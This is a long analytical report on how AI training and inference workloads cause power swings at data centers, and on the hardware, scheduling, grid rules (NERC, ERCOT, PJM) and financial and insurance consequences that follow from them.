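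Nvidia measured the 30% cut in one rack that trained a language model called Megatron, first with the old power supplies and then with the new ones. Perfect smoothing would lower the example campus's peak by only 25%, from 1,000 to 750 MW, and by 10% if the GPUs computed for 80% of the time. A 30% cut therefore suggests that the rack had deep or long pauses, or brief spikes above its normal high level. The reduction for a whole site is probably smaller, because racks don't all peak at the same millisecond.

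Santiago Grijalva, an electrical engineering professor at Georgia Tech, told Utility Dive in 2025 that the technology was "a moderate big deal" given Nvidia's dominance, but was limited to the company's high-end systems. Nvidia has also promised the new power supplies for GB200 racks. Operators with older servers or chips from other makers need a different solution.

In March 2026, Nvidia announced details of Vera Rubin, whose racks store about six times as much energy per GPU as the GB300's. Its GPUs continuously check the charge in the capacitors, an exchange of information that Choukse and colleagues had called for. In *Rubin makes inference a rack problem* (2026), Peddie reports Nvidia's later figures of about 10% lower average power and about 20% lower peaks over 50 milliseconds. Nvidia used different measures for the GB300, so the smaller percentages for Vera Rubin don't mean that it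 smooths power less well.

400 joules can supply 450 watts for 0.9 seconds, enough to smooth swings faster than about 0.6 Hz. That covers most of the 0.2–3 Hz range from the H100 job. But Vera Rubin racks can draw up to 330 kilowatts, compared with 145 for Blackwell racks. If that doubles each GPU's swing, 400 joules will only be enough to smooth swings faster than about 1.1 Hz.

Nvidia also says that the system "eliminates the need for massive battery packs" to handle large power swings. That may be true for fast swings, but the five-second pause in the example needs several times more energy than the capacitors hold. Nvidia engineers Huntington and Tu are more cautious in *800 VDC Architecture* (2026), writing that a site may still need more storage to meet grid requirements or to run on its own generators. Nvidia's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* (2025)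 assigns capacitors near the racks to swings lasting milliseconds to seconds, and large site batteries to slower changes.

The 2027 generation also changes the wiring. Nvidia plans to begin full production of 800-volt data centers together with the Kyber rack, which fits 144 GPUs where today's racks fit 72 (republished in AIwire, 2025). At a higher voltage, the same power needs less current and therefore less copper.

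Huntington and Tu describe a separate "power rack" that supplies 800 volts to Vera Rubin servers and was due to enter production in the third quarter of 2026. Each of its 18.3-kilowatt power supplies stores 1,200 joules. Twenty-four of them would store 28,800 joules, which matches the 400 joules per GPU that Nvidia advertises for a 72-GPU rack. The power rack can also hold backup batteries that deliver 80 kilowatts for a minute, but these are for outages. Equipment that supplies 800 volts to whole rows of racks could follow in the third quarter of 2027.

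Nvidia has published much about the design of the 2027 systems but no figure for how much they will reduce power peaks. Buyers planning a site around them have to guess how much of the smoothing the racks will do.

Dion Harris of Nvidia told Malik that the company runs its chips in its own data centers as well as selling them. He said it was working to make its deployments much smoother, from design and construction to power delivery. Harris gave no numbers and didn't mention broken equipment in the remarks she printed. Nvidia was more direct in its March 2026 announcement, acknowledging that load swings can put significant stress on the grid, on a data center's power equipment and on the servers.

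### Scheduling that keeps GPUs from pausing together

Software can also adjust the timing of GPU pauses. Suppose the example campus runs two equal training jobs, each alternating between 500 and 250 MW. If one job always pauses while the other computes, the campus draws a steady 750 MW without batteries or dummy work.

However, two jobs rarely repeat at exactly the same interval. If one repeats every 10 seconds and the other every 10.1, their pauses drift apart and then coincide again about every 17 minutes, when the full 500 MW swing returns. A scheduler could prevent this by slowing the faster job by 1%. That would be cheaper than most dummy computation, but it requires jobs of similar size and control over both.

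A single job is harder to rearrange, because every GPU needs the others' results before it can continue. Developers can start groups of GPUs one after another so that power rises more gradually at the beginning of a job. They already let GPUs send some results while computing others, because this shortens the pauses and speeds up training, but most large jobs still need a common pause at the end of each round. Asynchronous training removes that pause by letting GPUs continue with slightly outdated results, but Choukse and colleagues note that it can make the finished model less accurate or the training less reliable. They urge researchers to explore all these changes but did not test them as remedies for power swings.

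Ordinary efficiency improvements can also alter the swings. For example, *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) points out that less precise arithmetic changes the speed and size of power fluctuations as well as the GPUs' energy use. An operator may therefore have to readjust the smoothing whenever developers change the training code.

### Inference loads

Inference, the use of a trained model to answer requests, doesn't make a whole site pause at once. But each request causes a burst of heavy computing while the GPU processes the prompt. The GPU then generates the answer piece by piece, often limited by memory speed. Peddie expects AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in many steps, to make this demand more uneven.

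*Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak* (2026) compares two ways of scheduling these bursts. A server can read each prompt in one go, or it can split long prompts into chunks and work on other requests in between. Splitting reduced the average ramp by 7.0% under light load and by 34.6% under heavy load, while the peak hardly changed. Using measured power traces, the study estimates that a fleet of such servers needs about 24% less fast-responding reserve power under heavy load and 12% less under moderate load. Operators can get this benefit by changing only the scheduling, but they can't use it to fit more servers behind the same power connection.

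Mixing inference with other work only partly reduces power swings. In the simulations in *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026), mixing workloads smoothed total power, but changes in users' demand still caused ramps. The effect was weaker when servers were busier and requests lasted longer. The study uses 15-minute intervals, so its ramps matter for generator schedules and fuel, but much less for turbine shaft vibration.

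Inference could counteract the power swings from training. *Inference as Flexibility* (2026) models a 150 MW data center that runs both. When training power rises or falls too fast, the site adjusts how many requests each GPU processes at once, which changes inference power in the opposite direction, and a battery covers part of the remainder. Users get slower answers or less capacity as a result, so the method suits requests that nobody is waiting for, such as overnight document processing.

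## What grid operators and testing bodies now require

A grid-connected campus passes its remaining power swings on to everyone else on the network. Grid operators fear that these swings could make distant power plants oscillate, and that many data centers could disconnect at once, leaving the grid with more power than it can use. Most of the new rules address mass disconnections, which have already happened several times.

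### Sub-synchronous oscillations

A sub-synchronous oscillation is a fluctuation in power flow that repeats more slowly than the grid's 60 cycles a second. Some match the rhythm at which groups of power plants swing against each other across long lines, often less than once a second, and others match the 5 to 30 Hz at which turbine shafts twist. Sreemant Roy of Schneider Electric told Malik that sub-synchronous oscillations can damage equipment elsewhere on the network and that utilities worldwide are "very worried". Roy sells power-quality products, but ESIG's *Integrating Large Loads Performance Requirements*, a presentation from a nonprofit association of grid engineers, lists the same risk.

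A training job is an unusual source of oscillation because it can keep up the same rhythm for weeks. If that rhythm matches a natural frequency of the grid, the oscillation builds up as it would in a turbine shaft. Compared with the effect of a slow load change of the same size, the response grows by a factor of about

$$\frac{1}{2\zeta}$$

where ζ is the damping ratio, a measure of how quickly the oscillation fades on its own. With an illustrative ratio of 5%, the response is ten times as large. At a natural frequency of 0.25 Hz it takes about a minute to build up fully. A single pause therefore does little harm, while a job that pauses every four seconds could have the full effect.

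### Data centers that disconnect together

A short circuit on a transmission line makes the voltage dip over a wide area until circuit breakers isolate the line, usually within a fraction of a second. A data center's backup system may treat the dip as an outage and switch the servers to batteries and then to generators. The servers keep running, but the grid suddenly has surplus power.

In July 2024, a line fault in Northern Virginia caused about 1,500 MW of data center load to disconnect from the grid at 60 points and 25 substations. *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Willkie, attributes these figures to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards for the bulk power grid. The American Public Power Association quotes NERC comparing the event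 to a large nuclear plant coming online without warning.

A larger event followed on July 22, 2026, when nearly 3.9 GW of data centers switched to their own generators after a routine disturbance in the territory of PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and all or part of 12 other states. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability as Data Center Demand* (2026) calls it the largest such transfer in PJM's history and says it affected generators and power flows across the entire eastern grid.

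The frequency formula for an off-grid plant also shows why a grid's size matters. If an illustrative grid has 60 GW of running generators and an inertia constant of four seconds, losing 1.5 GW of load initially raises its frequency by 0.19 Hz per second, and losing 3.9 GW raises it by 0.49 Hz per second. The eastern grid is several times larger, so its frequency moved much less. Texas has a smaller, separate grid, so the same loss would raise its frequency faster. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has counted 28 events since the start of 2023 in which at least 100 MW of computing load tripped, Utility Dive reports.

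In the Virginia events, data centers reacted to a fault on the grid, and training swings were not the trigger. A site with a perfectly smooth load could still disconnect during a voltage dip, and staying connected through every dip would not prevent swings of hundreds of megawatts.

### NERC's Level 3 alert

On May 4, 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), which lists seven "Essential Actions". NERC issued the alert because it had observed sudden load reductions and significant oscillations that developed within seconds, too fast for operators to respond, according to its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026).

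| Action | Who should take it |
|---|---|
| Collect detailed data on each computing site, and model its servers separately from its cooling | Transmission planners, planning coordinators |
| Study how much load an area can take before it becomes unstable, and what happens if computing sites drop out together | Transmission planners, planning coordinators |
| Broaden the list of changes that trigger a new review to include growth, new electrical settings and a switch from, say, crypto mining to AI training | Planning coordinators |
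| Test new sites, where possible at full load, at no load and with the voltage 10% above and below normal | Transmission owners |
| Correct weaknesses on the grid side so that ordinary faults don't cut off computing sites, and help customers improve their own equipment | Transmission planners, planning coordinators, transmission owners |
| Install recorders that capture each site's behavior during disturbances | Transmission owners |
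| Set up direct communication with the sites and send them instructions when needed to prevent emergencies | Transmission operators, reliability coordinators, balancing authorities |

The alert is addressed to utilities and grid operators in the six roles in the table. Data center companies did not have to respond, since NERC had not yet begun to register them, although Malik wrote that the alert required big data centers to address the risks and submit responses by August 3.

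Despite the alert's name, NERC states that recipients are not obliged to take the actions in it and will not be penalized for ignoring them. They did have to acknowledge the alert by May 11 and answer up to 33 questions by August 3, depending on their role. NERC asked how much work each action would take, whether the recipient already did it, and if not, in which year it would start. A utility could answer that it had no plans to change anything, as long as it explained why.

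NERC must give federal regulators an anonymized summary of the answers. It does not appear to have published one by early December 2026, so there is no public record of how many utilities have acted.

The alert is better suited to disconnections than to power swings. It tells planners to collect each site's maximum ramp rate in megawatts per minute, but the example campus can drop by 500 MW in milliseconds and recover five seconds later, so its load may show no net change over a full minute. The alert also asks whether a site will train AI models, so a planner would at least know to request finer data.

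### What a load model leaves out

A load model is a set of equations that planners use to represent a customer when they simulate the grid. A simple model gives the customer's power use and how it varies with voltage. A dynamic model also describes what happens in the seconds after a voltage change, such as when the backup system takes over and how quickly the site returns to grid power.

According to Malik, NERC reviewed load models for more than 33 GW of operating data centers and judged about three-quarters of the models too limited to show the sites' dynamic behavior. She attributes this to "a September report", which can't be later than September 2025 because her article appeared in August 2026. NERC's list of its large-load work has one publication for September 2025, the Level 2 alert *Large Load Interconnection, Study, Commissioning, and Operations*, which calls validated dynamic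 models critical. That alert may be the source of the figure.

In a poor model, the simulated data center stays connected when the real one would disconnect. A planner who simulates a line fault then sees a brief voltage dip and a normal recovery, with no sign that the grid could lose 1,500 MW of demand.

Averaging can also hide a deep voltage dip. Grid power travels on three wires, or phases, and the most common faults affect only one. If that phase falls to 70% of its normal voltage while the others stay at 100%, the average is still 90%, which looks harmless. In a May 2025 webinar published by CIGRE USNC (2025), an engineering association, ERCOT said data centers were cutting their load during dips that looked shallow by this kind of measure, probably because the faulted phase had fallen below about 70%. It also suspected that some sites had protection systems it couldn't see.

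NERC engineer Dharmawardena (2025) said the standard composite load model could not represent all the characteristics of a data center, and that some planners were using a model of electric vehicle chargers instead. Better software can solve this only with better data. MRO, a regional reliability organization, reported in *Large Loads Continue to Reshape Power Grid Planning and Operations* that NERC found utilities generally had no direct communication with large-load owners and few recordings of how those loads behave in a disturbance.

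Grid operators who can't predict a disconnection have to keep a safety margin for it. According to ESIG's *Engaging with Large Loads*, ERCOT has therefore lowered the amount of power it allows across some groups of transmission lines, which forces generators behind those lines to produce less.

### The Texas ride-through rule

Ride-through is a site's ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance. Texas regulators approved a binding ride-through rule for large computing loads on July 9, 2026, effective August 1. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) contains the text. PJM's version is still a proposal. The limits below come from PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), dated September 1, and may differ from those in the version PJM filed in November.

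| Grid condition | Minimum time connected, ERCOT | Minimum time connected, PJM draft |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage at 110–120% of normal | 1 second | 1 second |
| 90–110% | No limit | No limit |
| 80–90% | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 50–80% | 0.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 35–50% | 0.25 seconds | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35% | 0.15 seconds | 0.25 seconds |
| Frequency at 57.0–57.5 Hz | May disconnect | 299 seconds |
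| 57.5–58.8 Hz | 299 seconds | 299 seconds |
| 58.8–61.2 Hz | No limit | No limit |
| 61.2–61.8 Hz | 299 seconds | 299 seconds |
| 61.8–63.0 Hz | 299 seconds | May disconnect |

A site may reduce its power use during a deep voltage dip but must return to at least 90% of its previous level within two seconds after the voltage recovers. In Texas, a site that briefly transfers its load elsewhere must return within half a second.

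Both texts also limit the current a site may draw during a voltage dip to 150% of its normal maximum, for at most half a second. Without a cap, power supplies that hold their power constant would draw more current as the voltage fell, reaching 150% when the voltage fell to 67%, and this would pull the voltage down further. A site that reduces its power in proportion to the voltage keeps its current steady.

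After a fault, breakers often reconnect a line automatically to check whether the fault has cleared, and each failed attempt causes another voltage dip. Some backup systems count the dips and disconnect from the grid after a set number. ERCOT and PJM prohibit this unless the equipment can't work otherwise, in which case the site must still stay connected through at least six dips in 90 seconds. Dominion, the main utility in Northern Virginia, requires sites to ride through six reconnection attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each, according to *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026).

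The Texas rule exempts sites that were operating by November 14, 2025, and some that had signed and funded their grid connections by then. They lose the exemption if they later make a large enough modification. PJM's draft is stricter with existing sites. Those of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above would have to comply by November 1, 2027, or within a year of starting commercial operation, whichever is later. If PJM found that a site was already endangering the grid, the deadline would be 90 days or less.

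A Texas site that fails to ride through a disturbance has 90 days to report the cause, another 90 to submit a plan and 180 more to carry it out, so fixing the fault could take almost a year. But ERCOT can disconnect the site immediately if it poses an imminent risk, which is a stronger threat than most fines would be. An off-grid campus such as Kilby is exempt from the rule until it connects to the grid, but the Texas permit freeze still applies to it.

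### The missing ramp-rate limits

Neither text limits how fast a site may change its load in normal operation. The example campus could meet every requirement in the table and still swing by 500 MW every five seconds, unless its contract with the utility set a limit.

PJM plans to develop a ramp-rate limit in the first quarter of 2027 and a broader set of design limits in the second quarter, Egan and Choi told a PJM committee. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees PJM and NERC, had asked in June 2026 whether such limits were necessary.

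The ride-through rules are also hard to apply to a load that swings on its own. If a voltage dip starts while the example campus is drawing 1,000 MW, the campus must return to 900 MW within two seconds after the voltage recovers, but the training job may have paused by then and need only 500 MW. The Texas rule has no stated exception for load that would have fallen anyway. A battery that holds the campus's draw at 750 MW would avoid the problem, so the rule may encourage smoothing even though it doesn't require it.

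A fast recovery can itself disturb the grid. If the campus dropped to zero and returned to 900 MW in two seconds, it would ramp at 450 MW per second. PJM's draft allows a slower return if studies show the grid needs it. A future ramp-rate limit will need a similar exception.

### National standards

NERC's standards, unlike its alerts, become mandatory once FERC approves them. In July 2026, FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) required NERC to file a first group of standards covering computing loads by December 31. NERC already planned to file by then, but FERC wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable offered.

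The standards passed their final industry ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements as Large-Load Transfers Raise Stability*). The rules would apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more. When NERC issued its May alert, it was considering lower thresholds of 20 MW and 60 kilovolts.

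In August, NERC (2026) posted three new standards for comment, covering modeling data and connection studies, communication with operators, and protection and monitoring equipment. Their titles don't mention ride-through or ramp rates. Texas RE, the regional body that monitors reliability in Texas, reports in *Large Load Risk* that a draft NERC white paper recommends the Texas rule as a baseline for later national ride-through requirements. FERC wants NERC's plan for the next group of standards by March 1, 2027.

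### What a developer has to prove

The Texas rule sets performance requirements and lets the developer choose how to meet them, whether with batteries, a different backup system or new settings on the existing one. ERCOT (2026) also requires evidence that the site will behave as promised, so the developer's simulation model must pass tests with shallow and deep voltage dips and with high voltage.

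For computing loads, ERCOT also wants the backup system's converter tested in hardware together with the kind of computing equipment it will supply. These tests check whether the simulation matches the real device. In one test, a frequency scan, engineers apply small disturbances at one frequency after another and measure the response. A strong or poorly damped response below 60 Hz would indicate that the converter could interact badly with generators or transmission lines.

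An operator needs a power recording from a comparable training job to learn how deeply a whole campus's power draw will swing when its GPUs pause together, because a scan of one converter doesn't show this. A developer who hasn't yet found a tenant won't have such a recording.

### Objections to the Texas rule

The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, objected to the speed of the process. In its *NOGRR Comments* (2026), the coalition asked for engineers from both sides to work through the options before ERCOT set requirements. Google supported the coalition's proposed changes. The coalition later argued that the Texas legislature had deliberately kept retail customers outside ERCOT's authority. Texas Industrial Energy Consumers, which represents large industrial users, wanted to replace the word "requirements" with "guidance".

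ERCOT rejected the legal argument in its *NOGRR Comments* (2026). According to Utility Dive, R. Floyd Walker, a lawyer on the state commission's staff, also rejected it, writing that the commission could delegate the necessary authority to ERCOT. The commissioners approved the rule unanimously, but a court could still decide the legal question differently.

Vistra, a power company, and others said the rule was unfairly retroactive because its cutoff date came almost eight months before its approval. Vistra proposed July 10, 2026, instead. ERCOT kept November 14, 2025, the date of its first impact analysis, so developers who signed later could have known a rule was coming. A July cutoff would also have let more sites connect without any ride-through requirement. ESIG points out that the industry learned from wind and solar plants that retrofits are expensive.

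The technical objections had more effect. The final text lets cooling equipment disconnect when voltage falls below 35%. The strictest limits on power reductions during dips apply only to sites that complete the required connection agreements after January 1, 2028. Before that date, any site may also disconnect if voltage stays above 108% for five seconds and threatens sensitive equipment.

Riding through one deep voltage dip, including two seconds of recovery, takes less than 0.6 MWh for the example one-gigawatt campus. A typical AI data center already has backup batteries that store several minutes of power, so its owner mainly needs controls and converters that return the load to the grid quickly. The Texas Blockchain Council, which represents crypto miners, told the commission that dedicated batteries would cost more than $1.6 million per megawatt, or more than $1.6 billion for the campus.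 That estimate is more relevant to crypto mines, which often have no backup batteries.

### The Colorado test site and UL Solutions

The National Laboratory of the Rockies near Denver, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, set up a test bed for the US Department of Energy in 2025, with its own GPUs and power generation. Martha Symko-Davies, who manages the program, told Malik that developers can test there whether their equipment handles AI's variable power demand. One power supplier, which Malik does not name, planned to use the site to test batteries and software meant to stop damaging oscillations between a data center and the grid.

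Malik's article gives no results. ON.energy almost certainly tested its 3.2 MW unit at this laboratory, because it is the Energy Department's only national laboratory in Colorado. That trial tested how the unit responded to jumps in the servers' demand, whereas a ride-through test would have to vary the grid-side voltage.

UL Solutions, whose chief executive warned Malik about arc flashes, tests and certifies individual products. Its sister organization, UL Standards & Engagement, publishes many of the standards UL Solutions uses, including UL 1778 for backup power systems and UL 9540 for energy storage. Both standards mainly cover safety risks such as fires and electric shocks. A buyer who wants proof of battery life has to ask the manufacturer for test data or write the requirement into the warranty.

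## What the swings cost developers, operators and lenders

A power swing can cost money before a campus opens, while it runs and after something breaks, and a different company often pays at each stage. The table separates the main costs for the hypothetical one-gigawatt campus, whose load alternates between 1,000 and 500 MW. In this example, one company owns the building and its gas plant, and an AI company rents both and brings its own chips.

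| Cost | Size on the example campus | Who usually pays first |
|---|---|---|
| Extra equipment at construction | About $100 million for a 250 MW battery | Owner, who recovers it through the rent or power price |
| Replacement parts | $9–16 million a year for battery cells; turbine repairs unknown | Owner, or the manufacturer under warranty |
| Wasted electricity | Up to $110 million a year with dummy computation | Tenant, if the contract passes on fuel costs |
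| Lost computing time | Roughly $10,000 a minute if the whole campus stops | Tenant, minus any credit from the owner |
| Late start | Interest on money already spent, plus the aging of any chips already bought | Depends on the lease |

The $100 million is based on an installed price of $400 per kilowatt, almost four times the price of the cells alone for a one-hour battery. The replacement cost is based on the earlier estimates of 7,300 to 13,000 full cycles. Over time, it is about the same for a battery four times as large, because that battery costs four times as much but lasts four times as long. A developer who buys too small a battery therefore pays less at first but doesn't save on cells over the years.

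### Who pays when power fails or arrives late

Under a take-or-pay contract like Microsoft's with Chevron, the supplier usually guarantees a level of availability and accepts a lower payment or pays damages if it falls short. Data center leases often include a similar guarantee, with credits against the rent. Both kinds of contract usually cap these penalties and exclude compensation for the customer's lost profits.

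The penalties are therefore small next to the tenant's loss. At an illustrative rent of $150 per kilowatt a month, the example campus costs its tenant $1.8 billion a year, or about $3,400 a minute. Even a full rent refund for the length of an outage would cover only about a third of a loss of $10,000 a minute.

Unlike ordinary outages, power swings raise the question of who is responsible when the tenant's own servers may have broken the owner's turbine. The owner can argue that the load was harsher than the contract allowed, and the tenant can answer that the owner agreed to supply an AI campus. A contract that specifies only the maximum load wouldn't settle the dispute, because the example campus never exceeds 1,000 MW. The contract would also have to limit the size, speed and frequency of the swings.

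Late delivery can cost a supplier far more than poor availability. Bryant writes in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (2026) that contract terms can protect landlords and lenders from delays, to varying degrees. The London startup Nscale has a $44.6 billion contract to supply computing to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Nscale warns investors in a filing that the contract gives it "only limited relief" for supply-chain delays. If Nscale misses its delivery dates, Anthropic may be able to cancel without paying anything.

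Bryant also reports that, after permit problems with a gas pipeline, Oracle issued a force majeure notice at Project Jupiter, the New Mexico campus that switched to fuel cells. Companies use such notices to claim relief for events outside their control. Oracle may be able to defer rent but still appears to owe some payments to the project's financiers. A tenant would find it harder to use this defense for power swings, because its own servers cause them and engineers described them publicly in 2025.

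A late start mostly postpones revenue, because a 20-year contract that begins a year late can still run for 20 years. If the owner has already spent $5 billion on the gas plant, a year's interest at 8% is $400 million. The tenant can lose more than that on its chips. At the earlier illustrative price of $30,000 each and a five-year life, the campus's 550,000 GPUs lose $3.3 billion in value a year, whether or not they have power. Buyers can avoid much of this loss if they learn about the delay early. Amazon, for example, typically buys servers only a few months before a data center opens, according to Bryant. Kilby's lost year probably cost relatively little, because it came before Chevron had committed the money to build.

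### What a minute of downtime costs

Jason Hoffman's point that idle computers cost more than the broken part deserves weight because his company, Switch, builds and operates data centers. But he gave no figures, and Malik names no source for her range of thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars a minute. She says the cost depends on the type of facility and its workload.

A range of $1,000 to $100,000 lost for each minute a campus is stopped is too wide to plan with. It corresponds to annual earnings of anywhere from about $0.5 billion to $53 billion.

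Two rough checks narrow the estimate for a gigawatt of AI computing. The GPUs on the example campus lose about $6,300 in value every minute, so an owner who earned much less than that would not recover what the GPUs cost. The second check is a market price. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, cites a SpaceX prospectus that records an agreement with Anthropic worth $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two data center clusters. That is about $28,500 a minute for both clusters, though Bryant says SpaceX was charging "astronomical" rates at the time.

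A figure of $10,000 a minute is therefore reasonable for the example campus. The upper end of Malik's range is hard to believe for a single gigawatt of rented computing, though it could be right if it includes the losses of businesses that depend on the servers.

Pricing an outage by its length understates the cost of short interruptions. If a training job saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and takes 15 minutes to restart, a one-second power failure wastes an average of 15 minutes of work plus the restart time, which together cost $300,000. Forty such failures, totaling 40 seconds without power, would cost $12 million.

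### The claim that some sites run 80% of the time

The unnamed financier who told Malik that some data centers have uptime closer to 80% also warned that the downtime could hurt investors in certain projects within 12 to 24 months unless operators fix it. Malik's article includes the claim among the reliability problems caused by power swings, but her account of the financier's remarks doesn't include what caused the downtime, how many sites have it or how it was measured.

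Taken literally, 80% uptime means 73 days offline a year, or 105,120 minutes. At $10,000 a minute, the loss is $1.05 billion. But this calculation assumes that the whole campus stops every time. A better estimate adds up the outages according to their size:

$$L = r\sum_i f_i\,t_i$$

Here r is the revenue per minute of the complete campus, fᵢ is the share of its capacity that outage i stops, and tᵢ is the outage's length in minutes. Three very different years could produce the same 80%.

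| What happened during the year | Lost revenue |
|---|---|
| The whole campus was offline for 73 days | $1.05 billion |
| One of ten equal halls was offline for 73 days, and the owner counted every day with an outage as downtime | $105 million |
| A new campus ran a fifth of its servers for six months and was offline for 40% of that time, then ran at full capacity without a failure | $210 million |

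The formula can also give a figure that is too low. If one training job uses all ten halls, a failure in one of them can stop the other nine until engineers restart the job on fewer GPUs.

"Uptime" could also mean the share of time the GPUs do useful work. A site could then score 80% even with a perfect power supply, because chips and network links fail too. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) says that AI training sites repeatedly stop and restart model runs to deal with failed computer components.

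The Uptime Institute report is the best independent source on outages, but it can't confirm or refute the financier's claim. It leaves out large AI sites because most opened too recently and their designs differ too much. It also measures how often outages happen and what they cost, rather than the percentage of time a site runs.

Ordinary data centers have uptime far better than 80%, according to the surveys. Half of the operators who answered in 2025 reported an outage with a noticeable impact in the previous three years, down from 74% in 2020. Among outages reported in the news in 2025, 55% ended within 12 hours. At 80% uptime, a site would be offline for 73 days a year, equivalent to 146 separate 12-hour outages.

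AI sites could be much less reliable than other data centers. According to Donnellan and colleagues, some developers built large AI sites quickly, using designs that resemble those of crypto mines and tolerate few failures. Shortages have also led owners to buy used equipment, or parts from suppliers with no track record in data centers, which probably contributed to several failures. Both problems can cause failures without power swings, although swings will make a weak part fail sooner.

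Outages would be unusually expensive at a gigawatt campus. The example campus would lose $1 million in 100 minutes. In the surveys, only one in five operators put the total cost of their latest major outage above that amount, including harm to their reputation.

The financier's 80% figure is believable for a site in its first months, or as a measure of useful GPU time. It is much less likely to be the share of time that power is available at a site that has been running for a year, but nobody has published a log from such a site.

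### What prevention costs

Recent deals show what spare generators cost. Hong (2026), in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*, reports that Anthropic agreed to take over orders for 1.7 GW of gas generators that OnePWR Solutions, a Texas supplier, had placed with Caterpillar. The $3.4 billion price works out to $2,000 per kilowatt and includes some of the engineering and construction capability needed to install the generators. Holbrook and colleagues give a much higher figure, roughly $5,000 per kilowatt of computing, for a complete off-grid plant, which also needs reserve machines, controls and wiring.

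The next table compares three ways to protect the example campus. The last column shows how much full-campus downtime each would have to prevent every year to pay for itself, assuming downtime costs $10,000 a minute.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Downtime it must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 250 MW battery | $22–30 million | 37–49 hours |
| 250 MW of spare generators | $25 million, plus fuel and upkeep | At least 42 hours |
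| Dummy computation | Up to $210 million | About 15 days |

The figures exclude financing. They spread the cost of the battery's converters and installation over ten years and the cost of the generators over 20. The battery's cost includes new cells and about $6 million of electricity lost as heat, and the cost of dummy computation includes the time it takes from training.

All three cost little compared with the $16.5 billion of GPUs they protect. The battery costs 0.6% of that sum and the spare generators cost 3%. Whether they are worth buying depends on the losses they prevent, which are still unknown. If power swings caused even a tenth of the financier's 73 days, and those days stopped the whole campus, a battery that prevented them would save more than twice its yearly cost. If the swings caused only a few hours of downtime a year, the owner would need another reason to buy a battery,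 such as avoiding turbine repairs.

Spare generators cost about as much per year as the battery but slow the frequency changes on the example campus by only a fifth. Their main use is to take over when another machine fails.

Gas turbine generators are also hard to get. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal* refers to a six-year wait for new orders. A developer who keeps 250 MW in reserve therefore gives up the chance to run another 250 MW of servers, which could earn $1.3 billion a year at the same rate. That lost revenue is a better explanation than the purchase price for why developers limit their reserve.

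Batteries also add a fire risk. Donnellan and colleagues found that major data center fires have gradually become more frequent and that lithium-ion batteries in backup systems are a clear contributing factor, though they note that the increase may partly reflect the number of new buildings. In 2025 a battery caught fire while workers were removing it from a South Korean government facility, and the fire disrupted hundreds of systems and destroyed hundreds of terabytes of data. Operators can reduce the risk by installing large batteries outdoors, away from the servers, but that takes land and longer cables.

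### How lenders could lose money

Lenders to a data center usually check whether its income covers the loan payments with some margin:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{\text{revenue} - \text{operating costs}}{\text{loan payments}}$$

Suppose a site earns $100 million, spends $20 million on operations and owes $61.5 million in loan payments. The remaining $80 million covers those payments 1.3 times, which is a comfortable level. If revenue falls by 20% and costs stay the same, coverage falls to 0.98 and the site can't pay its lenders in full. A reliability problem that engineers consider moderate can therefore put a heavily indebted project into default.

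Whether revenue falls that far depends on the contract. A lease that requires the tenant to pay rent during outages protects the lender, at least until the tenant cancels or goes bankrupt. The SpaceX agreement lets either side leave on 90 days' notice, so a customer could leave over repeated outages.

Bryant reports that borrowing costs are rising and lenders are becoming more selective. He attributes the financial risk to late projects, scarce equipment and inexperienced developers, and doesn't mention power swings. According to the research firm BloombergNEF, inexperienced developers are building almost half of the planned US capacity. Lenders also ask stronger companies to share the risk. The capefearadvisors newsletter describes a company that bought Google chips to lease to Anthropic and borrowed about $35 billion, of which the chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion. Such a guarantee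 protects lenders if a tenant stops paying, whatever the reason.

No lender appears to have published loan terms that deal with power swings. A lender who took the problem seriously would ask for a study of the turbine shafts, a battery warranty that covers the expected number of cycles, and a test with the tenant's actual training load. These would cost little compared with the loan, and an experienced engineering adviser may already ask for some of them privately.

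### What insurance might cover

No insurer appears to have publicly excluded damage from power swings or offered special cover for it. Malik interviewed insurers but quoted none, and the insurance trade publication Carrier Management ran her article without adding any policy terms.

Owners and insurers could dispute whether a standard policy covers a fatigue crack. Equipment breakdown insurance generally covers sudden failures and excludes wear. A fatigue crack could count as either, because it grows over thousands of cycles and then breaks the shaft suddenly. An insurer could deny the claim by arguing that the owner had run the turbine in a way that was certain to wear it out. It could support that argument with the same power recordings an engineer would use to find the cause.

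Insurance against lost income usually pays only after a waiting period. Such a policy might cover income lost during the three months it takes to replace a turbine, but not income lost to a hundred brief failures that each send a training job back to its last checkpoint. Insurance against a late opening generally pays only if the delay is caused by physical damage that the policy covers. Extra engineering time, the reason Chris James gave for Kilby's later date, would not qualify.

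Customers can also buy insurance against outages. In a 2026 survey that Donnellan and colleagues cite, 18% of organizations had insurance against outages at their cloud providers, and the share has been rising gradually. If more AI customers buy it, their insurers will have a reason to ask how the data centers protect their power supply.

### The gas risks in Anthropic's filing

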